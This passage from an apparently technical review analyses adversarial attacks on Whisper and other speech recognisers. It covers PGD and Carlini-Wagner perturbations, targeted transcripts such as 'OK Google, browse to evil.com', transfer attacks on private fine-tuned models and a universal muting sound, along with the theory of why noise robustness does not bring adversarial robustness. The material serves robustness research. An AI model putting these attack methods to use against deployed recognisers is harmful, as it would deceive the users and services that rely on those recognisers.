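So the encoder's features affect whether Whisper detects speech. Testing whether Whisper conditions its transcripts on noise would require a similar experiment on noisy speech. The experiment would erase the features for one sound, such as rain, and check whether errors rise only when rain plays behind the speaker.

### How far quiet sounds move the representation

Linear probes measure whether information is present, but not how much a sound changes the representation. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter than the Room*, measured this for eight frozen encoders: two from Whisper and six self-supervised ones from the HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 families. They averaged each encoder's last-layer output over time, giving a vector $e$ for the original recording and $e'$ for the same recording with an added sound. They defined drift as the cosine distance between them:

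$$d(e,e') = 1 - \frac{\langle e, e'\rangle}{\lVert e\rVert_2\,\lVert e'\rVert_2}$$

Drift is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. To judge whether a drift was large, Kovalev and Manocha compared it with the distance the same encoder produced between two recordings of an actor saying the same sentence in the same manner. They used recordings of 24 actors. They then added sounds at SNRs from 80 dB to −5 dB, either throughout the recording, only during speech or only in the pauses.

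Kovalev and Manocha added steady noise or a chord to the pauses in recordings and measured how loud it had to be to shift an encoder's representation as much as the difference between two takes. For HuBERT and WavLM, the added sound was still 24 to 34 dB below the recording's own background noise. For Whisper, it was 4 to 18 dB below. Whisper therefore tolerated added sound with at least twice the amplitude, but its representation still shifted noticeably under sound fainter than the recording's background noise. The comparison excludes wav2vec 2.0 because its distances were too small to measure reliably.

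Two details weaken the comparison. Each encoder is scored relative to how much its own representations of repeated takes differ, so Whisper may score well partly because its representations differ more. Testing with sounds in the pauses also favours Whisper, since both Whisper encoders were more sensitive to sounds that overlapped with speech, relative to the background level where the sound was added.

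Whisper's smaller drift is compatible with the finding that it retains more information about background sounds, because drift measures the size of a change, while a probe detects a consistent pattern. If rain always shifts the representation slightly in the same direction, a linear classifier can easily detect the rain. A larger shift that varies from clip to clip may be harder to classify.

The size of the drift also doesn't reliably predict how much performance suffers. Across seven sounds played throughout the recordings, more drift generally went with worse performance on four tasks, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. But moving a sound between speech and pauses often reversed the relationship. At 20 dB, sounds that were active most of the time raised the WER by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped with speech and by only 0.5 points when placed in the pauses, though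 they caused more drift in the pauses. These figures are averages across encoders, and they come from small recognisers that Kovalev and Manocha trained on the encoders' output, not from Whisper's own decoder. A shift in the representation changes the transcript only if it is in a direction the decoder is sensitive to and is large enough to make another word score higher than the correct one.

### What this implies for adversarial perturbations

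OpenAI trained Whisper to transcribe speech correctly despite the kinds of background sound found in web audio. The training loss did not require its internal representation to stay stable when the audio changed slightly. A model that adjusts to familiar sounds may therefore have no protection against an unfamiliar change computed to push its representation in a harmful direction. This is an inference from Whisper's training and from experiments with ordinary sounds, none of which involved an attacker.

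Training a model to give the same output with and without noise would not necessarily protect it against adversarial perturbations, because the training penalises changes only under the noises that researchers sample. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested StableToken, which converts speech into tokens for language models and is designed to keep its output stable under noise. A small language model using those tokens scored 96.7 on understanding clean spoken commands and 95.4 with random noise, but 35.0 with an optimised perturbation.

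A direct test of the inference would add random noise and an optimised perturbation to the same clips at the same SNR, then compare the representations at every layer and the transcripts. Researchers have made such comparisons for self-supervised models. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) found that random noise changed wav2vec 2.0's representation by 30% and gave a WER of 0.5%, while an optimised perturbation of almost the same strength changed it by 81% and gave a WER of 19.2%.

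*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compared how several kinds of noise at matched SNRs affect local dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which representations vary around a given point. For WavLM at 30 dB, hiss, chatter or a competing talker raised it by 0.55 to 0.77, while each of two optimised attacks raised it by 2.23. The pattern was less consistent for wav2vec 2.0, where an attack aimed at the transcript raised dimensionality by only 0.27, less than chatter did.

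Zhang and colleagues also ran a control on HuBERT. Their optimised perturbation produced a WER of 193%, but shifting it in time, so that it no longer lined up with the speech, reduced the WER to 14%. Random noise of equal energy gave 10%. The damage therefore depended on how the perturbation matched that recording, not just on how loud it was or what it sounded like.

The Whisper experiments measured errors under both random noise and adversarial perturbations, but compared internal representations only between clean and attacked speech. On one set of English recordings, Whisper large had a word error rate of 2.1% on clean audio, 2.2% with random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB, and 111% with an optimised perturbation at about 16 dB. These perturbations were audible, with about a sixth of the amplitude of the speech. Whisper's early layers changed little under attack, and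 in the last layer the cosine similarity between clean and attacked speech was still 0.854, compared with 0.079 for HuBERT. Whisper's transcripts thus became useless after a much smaller internal change than HuBERT's. Without the same similarity measurement under random noise, it is unclear whether the attack moved Whisper's representation further than harmless noise does, or mainly in a more damaging direction.

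## What small optimised perturbations do to Whisper

In one experiment, published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Olivier and Raj compared a mid-sized Whisper model with a recogniser trained only on audiobooks. In white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper made far fewer errors. When they attacked each model with a perturbation computed against it, at a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, the two made almost the same number of errors.

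### How Olivier and Raj attacked the models

They attacked nine Whisper models: English-only and multilingual versions of tiny, base, small and medium, plus large, which is only multilingual. Their baseline was a transformer from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They tested untargeted attacks on 75 LibriSpeech clips and targeted attacks on 17.

For the untargeted attacks, they used PGD and computed a separate perturbation for every clip and every model. With a recogniser that writes token by token, the loss that PGD raises is normally the one from training:

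$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P_\theta\big(y_m \mid x+\delta,\; y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\big)$$

Here $y_m$ is the $m$-th token of the correct transcript and $M$ is the number of tokens. The attacker gives the decoder the correct text before each token, even if the model would already have made a mistake, and changes the audio to make the correct token less likely. In normal use the decoder continues from its own output, including its mistakes, so the loss can understate the damage a perturbation does to the finished transcript.

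PGD requires the correct transcript, but an attacker without it can use Whisper's own transcript of the original recording, which is nearly identical when the speech is clear.

Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper at SNRs of 35 and 40 dB. One passage in their paper gives these levels as 30 and 40 dB, but its results table has 35 and 40, and the attacked clips Olivier released in *whisper adversarial examples* are in sets that average 35 and 40 dB. In earlier work on other recognisers, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) took 20 dB as a rough limit for noise that doesn't interfere with understanding and estimated that noise is imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB, but warned that both figures are approximate.

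### Loud random noise and faint crafted noise

For comparison, Olivier and Raj added white noise at 0 dB, as loud as the speech. Three of the models show the main result.

| Model | Training audio (hours) | WER in white noise at 0 dB (%) | WER under PGD at 40 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 960 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 680,000 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Whisper large | 680,000 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

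Whisper small makes 42% fewer errors than the SpeechBrain model in white noise but only 3% fewer under PGD, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Each of the 75 clips is 1.3% of the sample, so one or two clips could account for that difference. The attack probably hurt the two models about equally.

LibriSpeech suits this comparison because both models transcribe its clean recordings well. The SpeechBrain transformer had a WER of 4.11% on them in the earlier study. On telephone calls or strongly accented speech, a model trained on audiobooks would make many more errors even without an attack, and Whisper could do better under attack just because it did better to begin with. However, LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, the kind of speech the SpeechBrain model was trained on, and Whisper still has a large advantage there in white noise. That advantage might have been larger with pub noise,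 where Radford and colleagues found it most evident.

Whisper large has a WER of 32.6% with random noise at 0 dB SNR and 34.1% with adversarial noise at 40 dB, even though the adversarial noise has only a hundredth of the amplitude. The adversarial noise leaves the recording sounding almost unchanged, whereas the random noise would make some words hard for a person to understand too.

PGD at 40 dB does more damage to Whisper small than white noise at 0 dB, so optimising the perturbation gains the attacker more than a factor of 100 in amplitude. The gain is smaller against the SpeechBrain model, where PGD at 40 dB does less damage than white noise at 0 dB. The two models have about the same error rates under PGD, so the larger gain does not mean that Whisper small is more vulnerable. It reflects the comparatively little damage that random noise does to Whisper small.

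### Random and crafted noise at the same level

Comparing loud random noise with faint crafted noise omits the simplest control, which is random noise as faint as the attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran this control on 1,000 LibriSpeech clips, more than thirteen times as many as Olivier and Raj used. They scaled each clip to a peak amplitude of 1 and let the added sound change each sample by at most $\varepsilon$. For the random noise, they drew each sample's change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and for the attack they used PGD with 100 steps. They tested the base sizes of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, whose WERs on the clean clips were 5.25% and 3.94%.

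| Limit per sample ($\varepsilon$) | Whisper, random noise: WER (%) | Whisper, PGD: WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0, random noise: WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0, PGD: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.28 | 6.75 | 3.89 | 5.77 |
| 0.001 | 5.21 | 38.46 | 3.89 | 10.06 |
| 0.005 | 5.51 | 76.78 | 4.02 | 17.38 |
| 0.01 | 5.60 | 82.09 | 4.43 | 23.23 |
| 0.02 | 6.14 | 95.52 | 5.23 | 34.12 |

At a limit of 0.001, random noise leaves Whisper's error rate unchanged, while PGD raises it more than sevenfold. On Carlini and Wagner's scale, which compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech, this perturbation is at −60 dB, far quieter than their own attacks, which averaged −31 dB. If the speech has an average amplitude of about a tenth of its peak, a perturbation that reaches the limit at every sample gives an SNR of roughly 40 dB, similar to that of Olivier and Raj's fainter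 attack.

PGD with a limit of 0.0001, about three amplitude steps in a 16-bit audio file, raised Whisper's error rate by only 1.5 percentage points over clean audio. That was still slightly more than the increase from random noise at 0.02, which is 200 times as large.

PGD perturbations tend to have more energy than uniform noise with the same limit, because PGD moves samples by the sign of the gradient and tends to push them to the edge of the allowed range, while uniform noise spreads over the whole range. A perturbation that sits at the edge everywhere has 1.7 times the RMS amplitude of uniform noise. This can explain very little of the difference in WER, because doubling the random noise from 0.01 to 0.02 raised Whisper's WER by only half a point. Prescott and colleagues also scored both kinds of noise with PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the sound quality, which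 gives clean audio 4.64. At a limit of 0.001, clips with random noise scored 4.30 and those attacked through Whisper scored 4.12. At 0.005 the scores were 2.97 and 2.85, so the very high error rates lower in the table come from audibly degraded recordings.

Whisper did much worse than wav2vec 2.0 in this test, with nearly four times the WER at a limit of 0.001. Part of the gap may come from a few very long wrong transcripts, which can raise Whisper's average a good deal. Under attack, Whisper's decoder can keep generating text, while a CTC model such as this wav2vec 2.0 labels each frame of audio, which limits the length of its output. The 95% confidence intervals fit this explanation, at plus or minus 5.2 points for Whisper and 0.7 for wav2vec 2.0. Even so, Whisper's greater robustness to natural noise did not make it more robust than wav2vec 2.0 in this test.

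### Larger Whisper models resist both kinds of noise better

Whisper's natural-noise and adversarial robustness are somewhat related, since Olivier and Raj found that both improve with model size. Whisper large makes 37% fewer errors than Whisper small in white noise and 45% fewer under PGD at 40 dB. It also makes 46% fewer errors under PGD than the SpeechBrain model, so the near tie between Whisper and that baseline comes from using Whisper small in the comparison.

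OpenAI trained the multilingual small and large models on the same audio, so more varied data can't explain why the large one resists the attack better. The obvious explanation is that it has more than six times as many parameters. The attack still makes it get a third of the words wrong on recordings it would otherwise transcribe almost perfectly.

Another possibility is that the attack works less well on a deeper network. In a deep model, the gradient that PGD follows can be misleading, a problem known as gradient obfuscation, so the search finds only mild perturbations even though more damaging ones exist. In their earlier study, Olivier and Raj suggested this was why encoder-decoder models did better under PGD than encoder-only models. They noted that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is less affected by such problems, succeeded on every clip against the SpeechBrain encoder-decoder.

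That study also found that the robustness ranking depended on the attack. Transformers resisted PGD better than LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes audio one step at a time, but LSTMs resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack better. That attack made the transformer encoder-decoder output the attacker's chosen sentence in all cases, at an average SNR of 37 dB. It succeeded on the LSTM encoder-decoder in only 66% of cases, and with much louder perturbations, at an average SNR of 14 dB.

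Whisper large's 34.1% is therefore a lower bound on the damage that a 40 dB perturbation could do. A longer search, or one with a different loss, might raise the figure, perhaps by more than it would for the small model. Some of the benefit of size is probably real, since larger models also do better in white noise, which doesn't depend on a search succeeding, but the PGD results alone aren't enough to determine how much.

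### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

For the targeted attacks in their earlier study, Olivier and Raj used Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$c\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y_t) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $y_t$ is the sentence the attacker wants and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any sample. The first term pulls the transcript towards the target and the second keeps the added sound faint, with $c$ setting the balance between them. The limit $\varepsilon$ starts high and comes down as the attack succeeds. In such an attack the SNR is a result instead of a setting, and a high value means that the attacker needed very little sound.

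Olivier and Raj could make Whisper models transcribe unrelated speech as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", but the multilingual models were somewhat more resistant than the English-only ones. Training on more languages may not be the reason. The multilingual models were also trained on more audio, since only about two-thirds of the dataset is English speech with English text.

Seventeen clips are too few to distinguish between models with similar success rates. Each clip accounts for about six percentage points, and even if an attack worked on all 17, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 84%.

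The reported loudness of the targeted attacks is also hard to interpret. Olivier and Raj set 30 dB as the threshold for success, yet two of the average SNRs they report are 29.5 and 26.6 dB. They may have included failed attempts in the averages or applied the threshold less strictly than they describe, since successes that all reached 30 dB could not average less than that. Both averages are also below the 35 to 45 dB that their abstract gives for the attacks. At 26.6 dB the perturbation has about a twentieth of the amplitude of the speech, nearly five times as much as at 40 dB. Controlling the transcript therefore seems to have required a noticeably louder perturbation, at least for some of the models.

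The targeted attack on the SpeechBrain baseline has a 100% success rate at 37 dB. The earlier study has the same figures for its SpeechBrain transformer, based on 100 clips and a 5,000-step attack, which is longer than the one on Whisper. If Olivier and Raj reused these figures, the baseline faced a stronger attack than the Whisper models did, and its targeted result isn't directly comparable with theirs.

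### What else differs between Whisper and the baseline

Whisper small had about 700 times as much training audio as the SpeechBrain model, but the two also differ in size, and the SpeechBrain system uses a separate language model, trained on LibriSpeech text, to rescore candidate transcripts. Whisper small has 244 million parameters. *SpeechBrain* (Ravanelli, Parcollet and colleagues, 2021) lists 161 million for its transformer, but that total seems to include the language model. The download page for SpeechBrain's *asr-transformer-transformerlm-librispeech* lists a 291-megabyte file for the recogniser and a 381-megabyte file for the language model, which is about 73 million and 95 million parameters at the usual four bytes per parameter.

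Whisper base, with 74 million parameters, is the closest match by recogniser size alone. Smaller Whisper models generally do worse under attack than larger ones, so a comparison with Whisper base would probably make Whisper look less robust than the comparison with Whisper small does.

The language model also affects accuracy. Ravanelli and colleagues report a WER of 2.46% on LibriSpeech clean with it, while Olivier and Raj measured 4.11% without it in their earlier study. SpeechBrain's decoder chooses among 5,000 word pieces, while Whisper's chooses among more than 50,000 tokens and can write in dozens of languages, so an attacker has ten times as many wrong tokens to push Whisper towards at each step.

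The only baseline differs from Whisper in training data, model size, architecture and number of languages, so this experiment can't show what each contributes. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that a recogniser trained on enough varied audio becomes robust in general. If that were true, Whisper small should have beaten the audiobook model under PGD by roughly the same margin as in white noise. Another feature of Whisper, such as its large vocabulary, could make it more vulnerable and cancel the benefit of the data almost exactly, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

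### Newer models and other languages

Olivier and Raj's main results are for English audiobooks and the first generation of Whisper. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper medium and the newer large-v3-turbo in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. Their untargeted attack was PGD with momentum, in which each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. They kept the SNR at or above 27 dB by limiting the change to each sample to about 1/22 of the average amplitude of the speech. At 27 dB, a perturbation has 4.5 times the amplitude of one at 40 dB.

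Nafez and colleagues also tested fine-tuned copies of the models. Organisations often fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new weights secret. To imitate an attacker who has only the public weights, the researchers computed each perturbation on the original model and played it unchanged to the fine-tuned one.

| Model and language | Public model, clean: WER (%) | Public model, attacked: WER (%) | Fine-tuned copy, clean: WER (%) | Fine-tuned copy, same perturbation: WER (%) |
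|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Polish | 15.3 | 118.1 | 9.6 | 86.7 |
| Medium, Portuguese | 22.2 | 147.9 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| Medium, Arabic | 38.4 | 164.2 | 24.7 | 110.0 |
| Large-v3-turbo, Polish | 13.4 | 128.0 | 9.6 | 68.4 |
| Large-v3-turbo, Portuguese | 16.9 | 158.6 | 12.6 | 75.8 |
| Large-v3-turbo, Arabic | 37.2 | 158.4 | 24.9 | 106.1 |

Both public models have word error rates above 100% in all three languages, and character error rates between 79% and 89%. The failure Olivier and Raj found therefore persists in a model that OpenAI released two years later and trained on more than seven times as much audio.

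The table can't show which of the two models is more robust. Above 100%, the WER depends heavily on how much extra text a model outputs, and a model that outputs more wrong words is not necessarily easier to fool. A fainter attack that left some of the words intact would distinguish the two models better. These figures also aren't directly comparable with the English ones, because the perturbations were louder, the attack was different and the models made more errors on the clean clips.

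### What an attacker needs

Olivier and Raj added each perturbation directly to an audio file, which favours the attacker. If someone played the sound through a loudspeaker, the room would add echoes, the microphone would add noise, and the perturbation might no longer line up with the speech. They did not optimise their perturbations to survive these changes. Their results apply most directly to recordings that someone can alter before uploading, such as a video or a voice message.

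The attacker also needs the recording in advance, because each perturbation is made for one clip. Computing a perturbation for Whisper medium took two minutes, which is far too slow for a live conversation, and the attacker would not know what words came next.

An attack's success depends heavily on its access to the model. In their earlier study, Olivier and Raj tried a genetic attack, which needs no gradients. It keeps a set of candidate perturbations, scores each by the loss it causes, and combines and alters the best ones. After 2,000 rounds at an average SNR of 20 dB, it raised the SpeechBrain transformer's WER only from 4.11% to 21.6%. In the later study, PGD, which uses gradients, raised the baseline's WER to 63.2% with perturbations at a tenth of the amplitude.

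Withholding gradients would therefore make an attack much harder, but OpenAI has published Whisper's weights. Keeping a fine-tuned copy secret protects it only partly, as the last column of the table shows. On the Polish recordings, perturbations computed without access to the private copy of Whisper medium raised its WER from 9.6% to 86.7%. Nafez and colleagues found that such attacks still worked against models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

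Some attacks on Whisper target its control tokens. Olivier and Raj degraded multilingual transcripts by making the model misidentify the language. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a single 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models. Adding the sound before the speech made the model produce an empty transcript for more than 97% of clips.

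## Why resistance to random noise does not imply resistance to worst-case noise

A ten-second recording at Whisper's sampling rate has 160,000 samples. Random noise raises some samples and lowers others, and the effects of these changes on the transcript mostly cancel. An attacker chooses the change to each sample so that the effects add up. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the effects of random and adversarial noise, and ordinary training on web audio does little to close that gap.

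### The linear case

Suppose a recogniser has only two possible transcripts for a recording and chooses between them by the sign of a linear score:

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of $d$ samples and $w$ holds a weight for each. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Among all perturbations of overall amplitude $\varepsilon$, the one parallel to $w$ changes it most:

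$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2$$

White noise of the same amplitude points in a random direction. On average its energy divides evenly among $d$ perpendicular directions, and only one of them is the direction of $w$. The typical (root-mean-square) change in the score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big]} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

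The worst perturbation thus moves the score $\sqrt d$ times as far as typical random noise of equal amplitude. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives this result for linear classifiers. Ten seconds of audio has $d = 160{,}000$ samples, so the factor is 400, or 52 dB. If an attacker could change the transcript at an SNR of 60 dB, random noise would have to be loud enough to lower the SNR to 8 dB to move the score equally far. Doubling the length of the recording widens the gap by 3 dB.

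Real recognisers are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to models with a curved decision boundary, the surface where a model is undecided between two outputs. It also shows that an attacker who can search only $m$ randomly chosen dimensions out of $d$ needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. With 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is only about ten times as large, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with very limited control over the noise.

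Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image classifiers. Even when they restricted the search to 1% of the dimensions, the perturbations they needed were on average within 10% of the predicted size. Two of the classifiers classified ImageNet photos, for which $\sqrt d$ is also about 400.

The proof requires a very flat boundary. For fully random noise, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least $5d$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 800,000 times for ten seconds of audio. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of image classifiers, but not speech recognisers, and saw little curvature except where the boundaries of several classes met.

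### Why Whisper's gap is nearer 40 dB

White noise at 0 dB and PGD at 40 dB do about equal damage to Whisper large, so the measured gap is roughly 40 dB, 12 dB less than the linear formula gives. A flat boundary would produce a 40 dB gap in 10,000 dimensions. That number could be called Whisper's effective dimension, but it only restates the measured gap and is not a count of anything inside the network.

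Noise that favours some frequencies can lower the effective dimension. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi replaced $\sqrt d$ with a more general ratio for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled to a total energy of 1:

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2}{\lVert \sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert_2}$$

If the noise spreads its energy evenly over $k$ directions that include the direction of $w$, the ratio is $\sqrt k$. Pub chatter has much of its energy at the same frequencies as speech, so it is probably closer to the worst case than white noise is. This difference can't explain the missing 12 dB, because Olivier and Raj used white noise, for which the ratio is $\sqrt d$ whatever the weights are.

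The measured gap may be smaller than a ratio of 400 because a recording contains many words. Suppose ten seconds of speech contain 25 words, and the score for each depends on a different, perpendicular direction. To shift all 25 scores equally, an attacker needs $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times the amplitude needed to shift one. Random noise already affects all 25, so the ratio falls from 400 to 80, or 38 dB. If the attacker needs to change only eight words, the ratio is 141, or 43 dB. These figures are close to the measured gap, but the calculation is rough because words overlap in the directions they depend on, and one wrong word can cause others.

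PGD may also have missed more damaging perturbations, in which case the true gap is wider than 40 dB. A linear approximation is unreliable for noise as loud as the speech because the change is far too large.

Image classifiers can also withstand large random noise but fail under small adversarial perturbations. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found small adversarial perturbations for 94% and 97% of the images they tested on two ImageNet models. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of those images, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. At least one random perturbation caused a misclassification for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images. For small CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, the share was about 41%. It would have been far below 1% if the decision boundaries were flat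 and the attack had found the nearest point on them. Either the boundaries curve towards the image or the attack overestimated the distance to them.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that, for a flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given size crosses it shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Testing with random noise is therefore a very inefficient way to find adversarial weaknesses, even with thousands of samples per input.

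### The argument that the two kinds of robustness are linked

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue that noise robustness and adversarial robustness are closely connected. Suppose the boundary is flat, so that the model's errors fill everything on one side of a plane, called a half-space. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per sample and let $\mu$ be the proportion of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance from the clean input to the nearest error is then exactly

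$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The dimension doesn't appear, because only the noise along one direction matters. But the noisy copies themselves lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ away, so in high dimensions the nearest error is much closer than they are. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10-sized images with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away.

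| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Gain over the row above (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 $\sigma$ | |
| 1% | 2.33 $\sigma$ | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 $\sigma$ | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 $\sigma$ | 1.6 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the decision boundary only 1.6 times as far away. An attacker then needs a perturbation about 4 dB louder, which is small compared with the 40 or 50 dB gap between random and worst-case noise. A model with excellent noise scores can therefore remain easy to attack, even if Ford and colleagues are right that the two kinds of robustness are linked.

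Tolerating louder noise helps more. If a model has the same error rate at twice the $\sigma$, its decision boundary is twice as far away, so an attacker needs twice the amplitude. Under these assumptions, adversarial robustness increases by one decibel for each decibel of added noise tolerance.

Whisper doesn't seem to fit this prediction. When Olivier and Raj made their PGD attack 5 dB louder, the WER rose by 13.9 points for Whisper small and 12.7 points for the SpeechBrain baseline, or about 2.7 points per decibel. Whisper small's 1.7-point advantage under the 40 dB attack is therefore equivalent to less than 1 dB. In white noise, its WER was 37 points lower than the baseline's. That advantage is probably equivalent to several decibels, but Olivier and Raj tested white noise at only one level, so their results don't allow an exact conversion.

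Ford and colleagues tested the half-space prediction on image classifiers. They measured how much noise gave each model a 1% error rate, used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error, and found that most images lay close to the prediction. For one photo of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies received a particular wrong label. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

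Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a model errs on a proportion $\mu$ of noisy copies, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Errors that fill a half-space are the best case for the model. A model must therefore make few errors in noise to keep most noisy inputs far from an error. But making few errors in noise doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness, because some of those errors can still be very close to the clean input. Robustness to small perturbations of clean inputs can also improve without robustness to noise, as they found with an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits.

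The half-space is a much cruder model of a recogniser than of an image classifier. An image classifier outputs one label, while a transcript can go wrong at any word, so the set of errors is more like a union of many half-spaces. If 25 words are equally fragile and a noisy clip has a 1% chance of any error, each word has only about a 0.04% chance of error, and its boundary is 3.35 $\sigma$ away instead of the 2.33 $\sigma$ for a single half-space. WER also isn't the probability of crossing a boundary, and it is rarely zero even on clean speech. Recorded background sounds are not Gaussian, and they change during a clip. The 4 dB figure shows how slowly the distance grows, but it isn't an estimate for Whisper.

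### What training on web audio optimises

OpenAI trained Whisper to minimise its average loss on recordings from the web. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst-case loss $R_{\text{adv}}$, which is computed after adding to each clip the most harmful perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$.

For a small perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly with the audio. Nafez and colleagues use this to approximate the loss under that perturbation:

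$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2$$

The second term measures how steeply the loss rises when the audio changes in the most harmful direction. Adversarial training penalises this steepness, whereas ordinary training reduces only the first term.

Training on noisy data penalises the steepness only weakly. If a faint random noise $\delta$ raises the loss, its negative $-\delta$ lowers it by nearly the same amount, and both are equally likely. The linear effects cancel in the average, leaving a much smaller effect that depends on curvature. The effects of louder noise cancel less completely, so training on it could still move the boundary somewhat.

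Natural noise also almost never has a large component in the direction an attacker would choose. When white noise is added to ten seconds of speech at an SNR of 10 dB, its component along any one chosen direction has a standard deviation of about 0.08% of the speech's amplitude. An attack at an SNR of 40 dB has 1% of the speech's amplitude, all of it in the harmful direction. The white noise would have to be 12.6 standard deviations from its average to go as far in that direction, which happens less than once in $10^{36}$ draws. By comparison, Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio contain only about 245 million ten-second stretches.

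Real background sounds are concentrated in far fewer directions than white noise, so their components in some directions are much larger than this calculation predicts. Whisper was trained on many examples of noise in those directions. An attacker can perturb the audio in other directions, which are easy to find using the gradient.

### Features that are useful but fragile

High dimension explains why random noise rarely finds a harmful direction, but not why trained networks are so sensitive in such directions to begin with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the sensitivity comes from patterns that really do help a model predict the right answer. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = \pm1$, they define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label,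 and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but fragile. Training to minimise average loss favours any feature that predicts the label, so the model learns fragile features along with robust ones. In speech, a faint high-frequency pattern might help the model tell "s" from "f", but a barely audible sound could easily erase or imitate it.

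The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) trained a classifier on mislabelled images. Ilyas et al. slightly perturbed each photo in the CIFAR-10 training set until a standard classifier misclassified it, then relabelled the photo with that wrong class. For example, a slightly altered photo of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. When the new labels had been chosen at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In a harder version, all images from the same class were given the same wrong label, so the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong class. The classifier still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are also characteristic of the new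 class in ordinary photos.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%. But they also found many perturbations that fragile features don't explain. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points, because a perturbation that changes a real feature of the data should affect the copies too. For the smallest perturbations they tried, which changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64% of the successful ones shifted the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. They call these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful perturbations were of this kind.

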